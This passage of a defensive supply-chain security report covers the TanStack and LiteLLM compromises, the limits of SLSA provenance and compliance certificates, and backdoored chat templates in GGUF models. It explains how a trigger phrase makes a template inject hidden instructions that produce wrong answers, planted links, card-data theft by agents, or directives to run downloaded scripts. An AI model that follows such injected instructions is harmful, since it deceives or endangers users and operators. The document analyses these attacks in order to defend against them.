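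The evidence supports SLSA's position that TanStack's provenance was Level 2. The attestation that Kurmi reproduces doesn't state a level, and stating one wouldn't prove it, because the level depends on how the platform works. SLSA's blog described npm's provenance as Level 2 in May 2023, so the maintainers didn't downgrade it after the attack. GitHub also puts its own attestations at Level 2 by default. Developers can reach Level 3 there by building in a reusable workflow shared by many projects, but TanStack's attestation names the project's own release.yml. The strongest evidence is that the poisoned cache worked, which it could not have done on a platform that isolated builds, as Level 3 requires. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of conference slides, remarks that most teams say "SLSA" when they mean Level 2, which suggests that the confusion is common.

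The claim that Level 3 would have blocked the attack is partly true by definition, because a platform that lets one build poison another's cache doesn't qualify. Publishers still need to know whether a service offered as Level 3 isolates the cache. GitHub calls the separation of signing from the build job the key distinction at Level 3. That separation would have kept the signing identity away from the malware, but it would not have been enough on its own. If a reusable workflow still loaded the poisoned cache, the planted files could alter the package during the build, and the separate signing service would sign an accurate record of a malicious package. SLSA also points out that GitHub's approach moves trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow.

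### Ultralytics and the claim to be first

Kurmi calls the attack the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. Snyk goes further, saying that no earlier supply-chain attack had produced malware with valid provenance.

A December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a popular AI library for recognising objects in images, contradicts the broader claim. The attacker used a proposed change to run code in the project's GitHub workflows and poisoned its cache. Ultralytics' real release workflow then published two versions on PyPI that contained a cryptocurrency miner and had valid attestations naming the workflow. The attacker later used a stolen access token to upload two more malicious versions, which had no attestations.

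Kurmi's narrower claim still holds, because Ultralytics was on PyPI, the malware didn't spread by itself, and PyPI's attestations recorded who had published a file and did not use SLSA's format for build records. These differences matter little to an overseer. Seventeen months before the TanStack attack, a poisoned cache had already led to malware with a genuine attestation in an AI library.

### Which remedies would have worked

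Isolated builds would have stopped the attack before the release workflow ran, if the isolation covered the cache. TanStack moved in this direction on the evening of the attack, when it deleted all its caches and restructured the size workflow. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack later replaced its setup cache with a function that only restores files. These changes protect TanStack, but a rule enforced by the platform would protect every project on it, including those whose maintainers don't know about cache poisoning.

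Snyk recommends that publishers tell npm to accept uploads only from one named workflow on one named branch. This is sensible, but it would not have stopped this attack, because TanStack's records show that npm accepted the uploads as coming from release.yml on the main branch, as such a rule would require. Snyk's suggestion to give the publishing token only to the job that publishes is more relevant, because code running in a separate test job couldn't reach the token. The attacker would then have had to get malicious files into the publishing job as well.

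Source attestations record how a change entered a project's code, including who made it and whether the required reviews took place. SLSA proposes that users demand them alongside build provenance. Source attestations would not have exposed the malicious TanStack packages, because the attacker's proposal never entered the main branch and the two fixes that started the release runs were legitimate. They might have helped users catch the extra dependency, which pointed to code that no TanStack maintainer had reviewed, but only if the users' policy rejected every GitHub dependency without a source attestation.

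Independent rebuilding would have exposed the attack. A rebuilder takes the same source code, builds it on separate machines and compares the result with the published package. The poisoned cache would not have been on those machines, so the rebuilt package would have lacked the 2.3-megabyte file. An exact comparison requires a reproducible build, in which the same source always gives the same bytes. Many builds aren't reproducible, but a difference this large would have been obvious anyway. Rebuilding doesn't protect users who install a package before the rebuilder has finished. SLSA describes a stricter arrangement in which users download packages only from the rebuilder. That would have kept the malicious versions from reaching them.

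Alerts on releases from failed runs could have stopped only half of the malicious versions. SLSA points out that both malicious runs ended in failure, which should never happen to a run that has published something. The first run ended eight seconds after its packages appeared on npm. An automatic alert at that moment would have left more than five minutes to cancel the other run, which uploaded the remaining half at 19:26.

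SLSA estimates that such an alert could have cut the exposure by hours. This seems too high, because outside researchers reported the attack at about 19:50 and TanStack began to respond ten minutes later. The longer delay came afterwards. Maintainers can't withdraw an npm version that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's security staff to remove the files. The alert would also have come too late to help Grafana Labs much, since the malware was running there by 19:21. As TanStack acknowledges, the alert also depended on luck, because a more careful attacker would not have broken the tests and the runs would have succeeded.

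A registry could go further and hold each new package until the run named in its attestation has succeeded. This would have blocked all 84 versions, but it would not stop the more careful attacker. A longer waiting period would help against that attacker too. Kurmi describes a StepSecurity product that withholds new versions from a company's developers for a set time, such as ten days. StepSecurity has an interest in recommending it, but this attack supports the idea, since outsiders found the malware within half an hour. Urgent security fixes would also arrive late unless someone made an exception for them, and waiting works only if somebody else examines the packages in the meantime.

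Few organisations can check all this evidence for every package they use. SLSA therefore provides for a verification summary, in which a trusted verifier examines the attestations, decides whether the package meets a policy, and signs a single statement of the result. The value of the summary depends on the policy. A verifier that required a Level 3 build would have rejected the malicious TanStack packages, along with every other package that had only npm's built-in provenance. A verifier that required valid provenance from the expected repository and workflow would have approved all 84, and a user who saw only the summary would not have seen the failed run's number.

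## A certified company that shipped malware: LiteLLM in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway between applications and AI models. Developers write code for one interface, and LiteLLM sends each request to the model they choose from more than 100. It also tracks costs and enforces budgets. A machine that runs LiteLLM often holds access keys for several AI services, which makes it an attractive target. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026, in March and October.

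At the time of the first attack, LiteLLM's website displayed certifications under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used security standards. By the second attack, the company had a new SOC 2 report. Because these certifications describe the company rather than any particular package, they are even less useful than TanStack's package attestations for judging whether a given release is safe to install.

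### How a security scanner exposed the release credentials

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source program that checks software for known security flaws. Many projects run it automatically during every build. According to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maintainer Aqua Security, the first intrusion was in late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub workflows and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some old ones kept working. According to *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, the replacement took a few days, during which an attacker with one valid token could have used it to steal the new credentials.

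On 19 March the attacker released a malicious version of Trivy and tampered with a GitHub plug-in that many projects use to run it. Projects usually request such a plug-in by a version label, and anyone who controls the plug-in's repository can point an old label at new code. The attacker did this to 76 of the 77 labels, so workflows that nobody had edited started running malicious code. Each replacement carried the name, date and description of the original change, and GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions. Aqua Security suspects that the attacker moved the labels before publishing the releases as immutable, and advises users not to rely on the badge.

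The malicious script in the plug-in had 204 lines. Roughly the first half collected passwords and keys and sent them to the attacker. The second half ran the normal Trivy scan, so users saw the output they expected.

A scanner is a program running on the build machine, so it can do more harm than missing a problem. It has to read the project's files, and unless someone restricts it, it can also read the credentials of the other build steps. A project that adds a scanner without restricting it trusts that scanner as much as the step that publishes the release, although scanning doesn't require permission to publish.

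In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say that all the build steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. They say the build also downloaded Trivy without pinning it to an exact version, so a malicious version could arrive automatically. They believe that a compromised Trivy ran during the scan and gave the attackers the publishing credentials.

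After the attack, LiteLLM started moving unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing into four isolated environments. Under this arrangement, a compromised scanner could still produce a false report, but it could no longer reach the publishing credentials.

### The malicious releases of March

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they apparently bypassed the company's build process and uploaded the files directly. Both versions looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web domain that imitated LiteLLM's. The second version also contained a file that Python executes whenever it starts, so the malware ran even if no program was using LiteLLM. TechInformed, citing a researcher at FutureSearch, reports that a bug in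 the malware caused a crash that led to its discovery. FutureSearch says it was the first to alert PyPI.

Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of downloads over a 46-minute period, based on PyPI's data. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a much longer period and more downloads.

| Source of the figure | Time available | Downloads | Downloads per minute |
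|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given | Not given |
| Hnyk | 46 minutes | 46,996 | About 1,020 |
| PyPI | 152 minutes | More than 119,000 | About 780 |

PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself. PyPI received the first malware report 79 minutes after the upload, and LiteLLM's timing would put the quarantine before that report.

Automated systems often download the same package many times, so the number of downloads is not the number of victims. But it does show how few users had pinned LiteLLM to a version they already knew. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all installations fetched the latest version. Hnyk also found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them set no version limit that would have excluded the malicious releases. Developers could therefore install the malware without knowing that their software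 used LiteLLM.

The malicious releases did not affect LiteLLM's hosted service. Users of its official Docker image (a package containing the gateway and everything it needs) were also unaffected, because the image was built from pinned dependencies. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) gives the largest estimate of the damage, though its summary says only that the releases "may have exposed" those credentials.

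Comparing the package with its source code would have caught the March releases. The attackers never changed the main branch, so 1.82.7 would have failed the comparison. LiteLLM's staff later cleared 20 older versions on PyPI by computing each file's digest, searching the file for traces of the malware and comparing its contents with the matching version in the code repository. Build provenance could also have exposed the direct upload, as with Mistral's Python package, but LiteLLM adopted PyPI's provenance system only after the attack.

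### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 examine

SOC 2 is an examination defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An independent accountant examines a company's controls, which are the rules and routines that protect its systems, such as rules on who may log in to a server or who must approve a change. The examination can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

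The scope can be narrow. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type 1 report on a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to its title page, it covers one named platform and the design of the controls relevant to its security as of 1 August 2025. The report doesn't show that METR's other systems are secure, or that employees followed the controls in September.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security management. It requires an organisation to identify its security risks, choose controls for them, and keep checking whether those controls work. A certification body audits this process within a stated scope. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

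Under either standard, an auditor might check that LiteLLM has a rule requiring approval for new versions and look at a sample of past approvals, but doesn't examine the code of a given release. A report completed before 24 March could not have covered 1.82.7 in any case. A certificate also contains no digest of a package, so users can't match it to the file they are about to install.

### Would a sound certificate have prevented the March attack?

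A good audit might have helped, because these standards cover the kind of weaknesses LiteLLM's build had. Auditors look at access to credentials, and according to TechInformed, the SOC 2 criteria include one on managing vendors. If an auditor had objected to keeping the publishing credentials where every build step could read them, and LiteLLM had moved them, the compromised scanner would have had much less to steal.

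However, both standards leave companies a lot of freedom in choosing their controls. A company can have a sensible process for managing suppliers and still fail to pin one scanner to a fixed version. Attackers got in through the Trivy scanner, but an auditor would probably have correctly recorded that LiteLLM scanned its software and counted this in its favour, since regular scanning for known flaws is a common security control.

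An annual audit was also very unlikely to fall in the five days between Trivy becoming malicious on 19 March and the attackers publishing the LiteLLM releases. Apostol similarly concludes in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that compliance audits set a baseline for policy but don't inherently prevent malware from arriving through a dependency. A sound certificate could have made the March attack less likely, but users had no reason to treat it as evidence that a new release was clean.

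### Were LiteLLM's certificates sound?

According to Apostol, LiteLLM obtained its certifications through Delve, a startup that sells software for preparing compliance audits. TechCrunch reported the same connection on 26 March. An anonymous writer who worked for one of Delve's clients had already accused the startup of fraud.

deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company supplied clients with fabricated evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. The article also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before they had reviewed anything, and that the audit firms then simply approved them. It describes a public "trust page" that presented the writer's company as secure before the company had done any compliance work.

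If these allegations are true, the problem was that the checking itself was compromised. A SOC 2 report is valuable because the auditor is independent of the company that prepared the evidence, and the AICPA requires auditors to be independent in fact and in appearance. A customer would learn almost nothing from a report whose conclusions came from the company that prepared the evidence, even if the report described its scope accurately.

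Delve denied the accusations on 20 March, saying that it neither conducts audits nor issues fake reports. It said independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports and customers can bring their own auditor. On 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM attack, it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system.

The writer makes detailed accusations, citing leaked reports and the experience of several clients, but is anonymous and has a grievance against the company. Delve's point that outside auditors sign the reports doesn't answer the central allegation, which is that the auditors signed conclusions Delve had written. Resolving this would require the auditors' working papers, which should show what they tested and when they reached their conclusions.

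Even proof of Delve's misconduct towards other clients would not show what happened in LiteLLM's audits. On 30 March, LiteLLM announced that it would seek new SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certifications with Vanta, another compliance company, and look for independent auditors. The announcement didn't mention Delve. LiteLLM may have doubted its old certificates, but any company might want new ones after such an attack, so the switch to Vanta doesn't show that the old ones were false.

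### October: one attacker, two approvals

LiteLLM announced its new SOC 2 Type 2 report on 8 September, and six weeks later its own release process published malware. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reconstructs how this happened.

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file from view and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
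2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. There the attacker found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave full access to all its repositories. The agents used this token to propose code changes, a task that needed far fewer rights.
3. With the owner's token, the attacker ran workflows that collected other secrets, including the tokens of two engineers who could maintain the project.
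4. The attacker tried to make the release system take its code from a malicious repository. The proposed change failed to get approval, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pushed the change through.
5. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

LiteLLM normally required a special account tied to a physical device in its office to approve releases. It had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. Requiring two people protects against one careless or malicious engineer, but the release system could only check for two accounts, and a single attacker controlled both.

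Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the office-device rule anyway. But that would have left another suspicious entry in the logs, and Wang believes the attacker used separate tokens to avoid attention. The relaxed rule probably made the attack harder to notice, though the attack was possible without it.

LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0. The company had started signing its Docker images after the March attack, partly so that users could recognise releases published with stolen credentials. This was a reasonable response because the March files never passed through the release process, but the malicious October version did. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with short-lived keys, but an attacker who controls the release process could still obtain a valid signature, as the TanStack attacker did.

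The malicious files appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed them shortly before 13:00, and PyPI had frozen the release by 13:23. The attackers also reached the public Docker images, which had been safe in March. The compromised images stayed available until about 14:20. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing which AI models they could reach with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals use such accounts to run AI services at the victim's expense. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

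### What the new SOC 2 report could have covered

The exposed key was still valid when LiteLLM announced its new report. *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* attributes the validation to an independent auditor but does not name the firm, the audit period or the systems in scope. If the period ended before 27 May, or the experimental agent platform was out of scope, the auditor had no reason to look for the key.

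A competent auditor could also have missed it. Suppose a company accidentally exposes 40 keys during the audit period and revokes 39 of them. An auditor who checks 10 of the 40 cases at random has a 10/40, or 25%, chance of finding the failure. The other 75% of the time, the auditor will correctly report that the company revoked every key in the sample. This is useful evidence that employees usually follow the rule, but an attacker needs only the one key they forgot to revoke.

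The approval rule changed in the week of the attack, long after the report, so no audit of past months could have covered it. LiteLLM could have prevented this part of the problem by treating any change to its release rules as a security event that needs separate approval, ideally from someone outside the GitHub organisation.

LiteLLM wrote that its renewed SOC 2 report completed the programme it had announced in March, but that plan had also covered ISO 27001. As of October, the company had announced no new ISO 27001 certificate. Its *Data Privacy and Security* page for prospective customers lists only SOC 2 Type II under the question of whether the company has been audited or certified. The ISO 27001 recertification hasn't necessarily failed, since it may be unfinished or missing from the page.

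The October attack is some evidence that replacing a disputed certificate is not enough. It is weak evidence about how much good audits help in general, because it is one case and the quality of the new audit is unknown.

### Certifying a company and certifying a system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the management-system approach to AI. It requires an organisation that develops or uses AI to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, oversee its suppliers and improve its processes over time. A certificate shows that an auditor found such a process in place within the stated scope. Because the certificate belongs to the organisation, it could remain valid even if the company replaced its model the next day.

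A certificate for a system would need to identify it, for example by listing the digests of its weights, code and settings, and to lapse when a relevant part changed. Code reviews come closer to this than company audits do. LiteLLM had the security firm Veria Labs examine its gateway after March, and another firm, Trail of Bits, had finished a later review by late November. Such reviews can find flaws that attackers might exploit, but they would not have exposed either malicious release, because the March malware was not in the code on LiteLLM's main branch and the October malware came from the attacker's repository.

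The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems for uses it classifies as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, to carry out a conformity assessment before selling them. The assessment checks the system itself against requirements that include risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For many high-risk uses, the provider can do the assessment itself. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't replace it.

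Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This means either a change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, or a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count.

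Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants and sends its requests through LiteLLM. The company assesses the program with LiteLLM 1.82.6, and an automatic update then installs 1.82.7, which contains malware that steals the company's credentials. LiteLLM is part of the system for selecting applicants, even though it doesn't select them itself. The company may have planned for routine updates, but it did not plan for this malware, which undermines the program's cybersecurity, so there is a good argument that the update is a substantial modification.

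The rule would not have alerted anyone, though. The company would have seen an ordinary update with a slightly higher version number, and would not have known that a new assessment was due until someone else found the malware. The rule helps earlier if it leads companies to pin every component and review each change before installing it. Urgent security fixes then need a fast procedure, which a provider can plan in the original assessment.

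Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 in areas such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a provider has to check the current legal text before relying on the original dates. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for new general-purpose models since August 2025, but neither requires a conformity assessment when a company updates its gateway.

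## Genuine weights with a malicious chat template

Both malicious LiteLLM releases put malware in ordinary software around a model. The file that holds the model can also carry an attack, even when nobody has changed the weights. In November 2026 a researcher found five model repositories on Hugging Face whose chat templates inserted hidden instructions into users' conversations. Earlier that year, two research teams had shown that such templates work on many models and that Hugging Face's scans miss them.

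### What a GGUF file contains

Developers usually publish a new model's weights at full precision. People who run models on their own computers mostly download another version, a single file in a format called GGUF. *GGUF*, Debian's copy of the format's specification, describes a binary format that loads quickly and contains everything needed to load a model. The weights inside are usually quantized (rounded to fewer bits). Pillar Security, an AI security company, says this can make a model 50% to 75% smaller.

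A GGUF file has four main parts, in this order:

1. The header identifies the format and its version, and gives the number of metadata entries and of tensors (arrays of weights).
2. The metadata describes the model's architecture and tokenizer. It also contains the chat template.
3. A table gives the position and shape of each tensor.
4. The weights fill the rest of the file, usually several gigabytes.

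*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026. GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantized models there. The files contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates, presumably because models of the same family tend to share one.

### What the template does at each request

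A language model continues a text and has no built-in way to distinguish speakers, so the chat template marks who said what. Suppose a hospital runs Larkfield's medical chatbot, Heron, with a standing instruction to answer questions about medicines, and a nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. The chat program passes the instruction and the question to the template. The template puts markers around each one to show whether it came from the operator or the user, joins them, and adds a marker that opens the model's reply. The model continues from there. When the nurse asks a second question, the template runs again on the whole conversation.

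A malicious template can do all this correctly and also add a sentence. In the attack that Fogel and colleagues studied, the template checks whether the latest user message contains a trigger phrase, such as "please answer precisely". If it does, the template puts a hidden instruction at the top, ahead of the operator's. The nurse doesn't see this instruction, only the question and the answer.

Let θ be the weights, T the original template, m the conversation, τ the trigger and π the hidden instruction. The altered template T′ then gives

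T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the latest user message in m contains τ;
T′(m) = T(m), otherwise.

The original file contains the weights θ and the chat template T, and the attacker's file contains the same weights with a malicious template T′. A check that hashes only the weights passes because h(θ) is the same for both files. It correctly verifies the weights, which are the largest part of the file, but doesn't cover the template.

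Testing the model doesn't help much either, because the two templates produce the same text without the trigger. A hospital that tried Heron on a thousand ordinary questions would see the original model's answers.

Input and output filters are likely to miss this attack. An input filter examines the nurse's message before the template adds the hidden instruction. An output filter examines the model's answer, but a wrong dose in a fluent sentence looks like any other answer. A filter between the template and the model could read the hidden instruction, but it would have to distinguish that instruction from the hospital's own, which the template presents to the model in the same way.

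### How well the attack worked in tests

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the clean or the altered template, and with or without the trigger phrase. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but incorrect answers.

| | Clean template, no trigger | Altered template, trigger present |
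|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 90% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |

The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when one model was asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, it changed the priesthood to medicine and kept the rest of the sentence almost the same.

With only the trigger or only the altered template, accuracy shifted by 1.7 percentage points on average, which Fogel and colleagues describe as no measurable degradation. GPT-OSS-20B shifted by 6 points, but the altered template adds nothing when the trigger is absent, so shifts like this must come from something else, such as the extra words of the trigger phrase or variation between runs.

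The team repeated the tests for three of the models on four inference engines (programs that load and run a model): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The results were similar on all four, as one would expect, because each engine runs the template that comes with the file.

A second hidden instruction made models insert a web address chosen by the attacker. They did so in 90% of cases when the address was to appear openly, 81% when it was to be hidden in the formatting, and 67% when it was to be encoded. Models that follow instructions well tended to be more vulnerable, though Fogel and colleagues don't claim to have shown that one causes the other.

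The consequences are more serious for agents because they take actions as well as answer questions. The researchers gave a web-browsing agent a model with an altered template and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the invented card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that did not reach the checkout.

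On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that face planted instructions, the attack succeeded in 69% of triggered cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. The paper's conclusion that altered templates "reliably hijack tool use" is therefore too strong for Qwen3-8B, though that model rarely refused. More often, it disregarded the hidden instruction while reasoning or ran out of space before it could act.

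Defences against planted instructions did little, because they look for them in emails, web pages and other material the agent reads while working. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate for Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks.

### What the platform's scans looked for

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and removed them after recording the scan results. The platform's scans raised no warning. They look for known malware, unsafe data formats that can run code when loaded, and flaws in binary files. A chat template is plain text that uses only ordinary features of its template language, so each scanner worked correctly.

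In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) independently found the same gap in templates that ship with the tokenizer. The weakness therefore extends beyond GGUF to formats that keep the template in a separate file, which an attacker can alter just as easily. When the researchers asked a language model to judge whether templates were malicious, it caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones.

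The Fogel team had reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system and planned no immediate changes. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. That division of responsibility has some merit when users can see what to review, but few people know that a model file contains a template.

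### Five repositories in November 2026

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported the first such attacks found in the wild. On 26 November, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones from two accounts. Users had downloaded these repositories 2,428 times by the next day.

The account Mir2k offered two models with a Windows trojan after the last tensor in each file. Programs that run GGUF models never read that region, so the models worked normally. The chat templates were clean when Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates with versions that made the model start every reply with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would start the trojan, which could steal passwords and record keystrokes.

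The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model. If a user's message contained "What is", their chat template inserted a fake system directive for any agent that could run commands on the computer. The directive was to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its effect is unknown.

The "2400+ victims" in the report's title are downloads, which Düzgün notes are not the same as people. Other facts suggest that far fewer computers were infected. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to Mir2k, and those who downloaded before 26 November got the trojan without the template that led users to it. After that date, someone still had to run the command. The timdedid models could do harm only if an agent had permission to run commands and followed the directive.

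*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy, by which time the count had reached 2,807. The takedown didn't remove copies hosted elsewhere, and KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library on 29 November. The German site identified the model without downloading it, by matching the digest in Ollama's listing to that of the malicious file.

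Antivirus programs and the type of scanner Hugging Face uses raised no alert on the live files. File size may be part of the reason. KIberblick notes that Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, and one of Mir2k's models had nine billion parameters, which take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits each.

The templates in Mir2k's files were clean at upload, though an inspection then could have found the trojan by checking past the last tensor. Anyone who approved a model on 24 November and let their software fetch the latest version would have received the malicious template two days later. Comparing the weights of the two versions would have shown no difference.

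All five repositories advertised "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, which are altered to refuse fewer requests. This is effective bait because the original developer rarely offers such a version, so users have to get it from a stranger. Demand is considerable. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counts more than 6,500 models with such labels on the platform in July.

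### Malware in the other supporting files

The chat template is one of several supporting files that can do harm. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a discovery by the security company JFrog. On 24 November, an account published what looked like a version of Meta's Llama model. Its configuration file directed the loading software to the attacker's own Python code, which collected passwords and access keys. If the user had allowed the model to run its own code, the malware ran before the software read any weights. Two files in a format normally used for weights contained the same malware, and the chat template tried to break out of the restricted environment where most programs run templates.

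JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and tested the model. The model first infected the agent's own machine, and the stolen data it posted to Hugging Face included the agent's keys. Five hours later, the account published a second model that contained no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

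That second model had no weights for a signature check to examine, but loading it could still have exposed a server's credentials. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a similar case, in which a repository copied the model card of a genuine OpenAI release almost word for word and added a loading script that installed malware.

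### Signing the whole file, and who can sign it

One remedy is to sign the template along with the weights. This is simple in GGUF because everything is in a single file, so one signature covers the weights, the template and any bytes after the last tensor. In other formats, the publisher has to include the template file in the signed manifest.

The signature would not cover a template loaded from outside the model file. Inference engines let users replace the file's template with another, and an attacker who could change that setting would not need to alter the file. Signing also would not have stopped Mir2k, who could have signed both the clean and malicious versions.

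A larger difficulty is that developers like Larkfield seldom make the GGUF files. Fogel and colleagues explain that developers typically release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to produce the quantized versions that people run. Suppose a volunteer called Otterbyte converts Heron. Rounding changes the weights, and the conversion packs several files into one, so no digest in Larkfield's manifest matches Otterbyte's file, and Larkfield's signature can't verify it even if Otterbyte is honest.

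Otterbyte could sign the new file, but the signature would be just as valid if Otterbyte had changed the contents. A provenance attestation could also record Larkfield's signed release as the input and the GGUF file as the output. If the conversion were reproducible, someone else could then check it. But Fogel and colleagues found that GGUF files circulate with no signatures or build records.

Users fall back on popularity, which attackers can fake. The copy of OpenAI's release reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) says the attackers probably inflated that number. Six more repositories used a similar loading script, and at least four of them had "GGUF" in their names, like ordinary conversions by a volunteer.

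### Comparing templates

The template is easier to check than the rest of the file, because a converter has no need to change it. Suppose Otterbyte makes two GGUF files from Heron, one honest and one with a malicious template. The available checks would give these results:

| Check | Honest file | File with malicious template |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's signature on the original release | Fails | Fails |
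| Otterbyte's signature on the GGUF file | Passes | Passes |
| Weights compared with another conversion made the same way | Same | Same |
| Test questions without the trigger | Normal answers | Normal answers |
| Template compared with Larkfield's | Same | Different |
| Template looked up in a list of reviewed templates | Found | Not found |

Only the last two checks tell the files apart.

Fogel and colleagues have released a tool for the first of these. It extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their digests and shows which lines differ. Their malicious additions were under ten lines long, so a reader could easily miss them in a template of several hundred lines, but the comparison makes them obvious. A company could run the tool automatically before loading any model. The user could also take the reference digest from Larkfield's manifest if Larkfield had signed its template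 as a separate file and the converter had copied the text exactly.

The researchers themselves doubt that this would work at scale, because many organisations legitimately edit templates to add their own instructions or safeguards, and each edit would trigger an alarm. That is a good argument against blocking every altered template across a platform. It is weaker for someone downloading a stranger's conversion, who has good reason to ask why the template differs. An organisation that edits its own templates can keep the edited version as its reference.

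Platforms could instead scan templates for suspicious patterns. Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for templates that go through the messages, check a user's message for a particular phrase and then insert a system instruction. This would have caught their own examples, and the timdedid template also fits this pattern. Mir2k's template added its instruction to every conversation, so a scanner that required a trigger phrase could have missed it. An attacker who knows the pattern can also disguise it, for example by encoding the trigger.

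A list of reviewed templates avoids this contest because it doesn't depend on recognising malice. However well an attacker disguises an addition, the altered template has a new digest and isn't on the list. Such a list is practical because there are only 3,130 distinct templates, each covering about 575 files on average. If each review took half an hour, reviewing them all would take about 1,565 hours, or roughly nine months for one full-time reviewer.

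The list would need upkeep, since Faisal puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310 by late November, about a quarter more than in April. Harmless edits would also have to wait for review. Reviewers would have to read every template rather than approve the common ones, because an attacker can upload the same malicious template a thousand times. Each entry should also name the models it belongs to, since a model can perform badly with another family's template.

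Users don't have to wait for a platform to do this. ThreatRoundup recommends that teams load models with their own reviewed template instead of the one in the file. This would have disarmed all five November models, but it would have left Mir2k's trojan on the disk, and a malicious repackager could still alter the weights.

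## Models that pass evaluation and change when compressed

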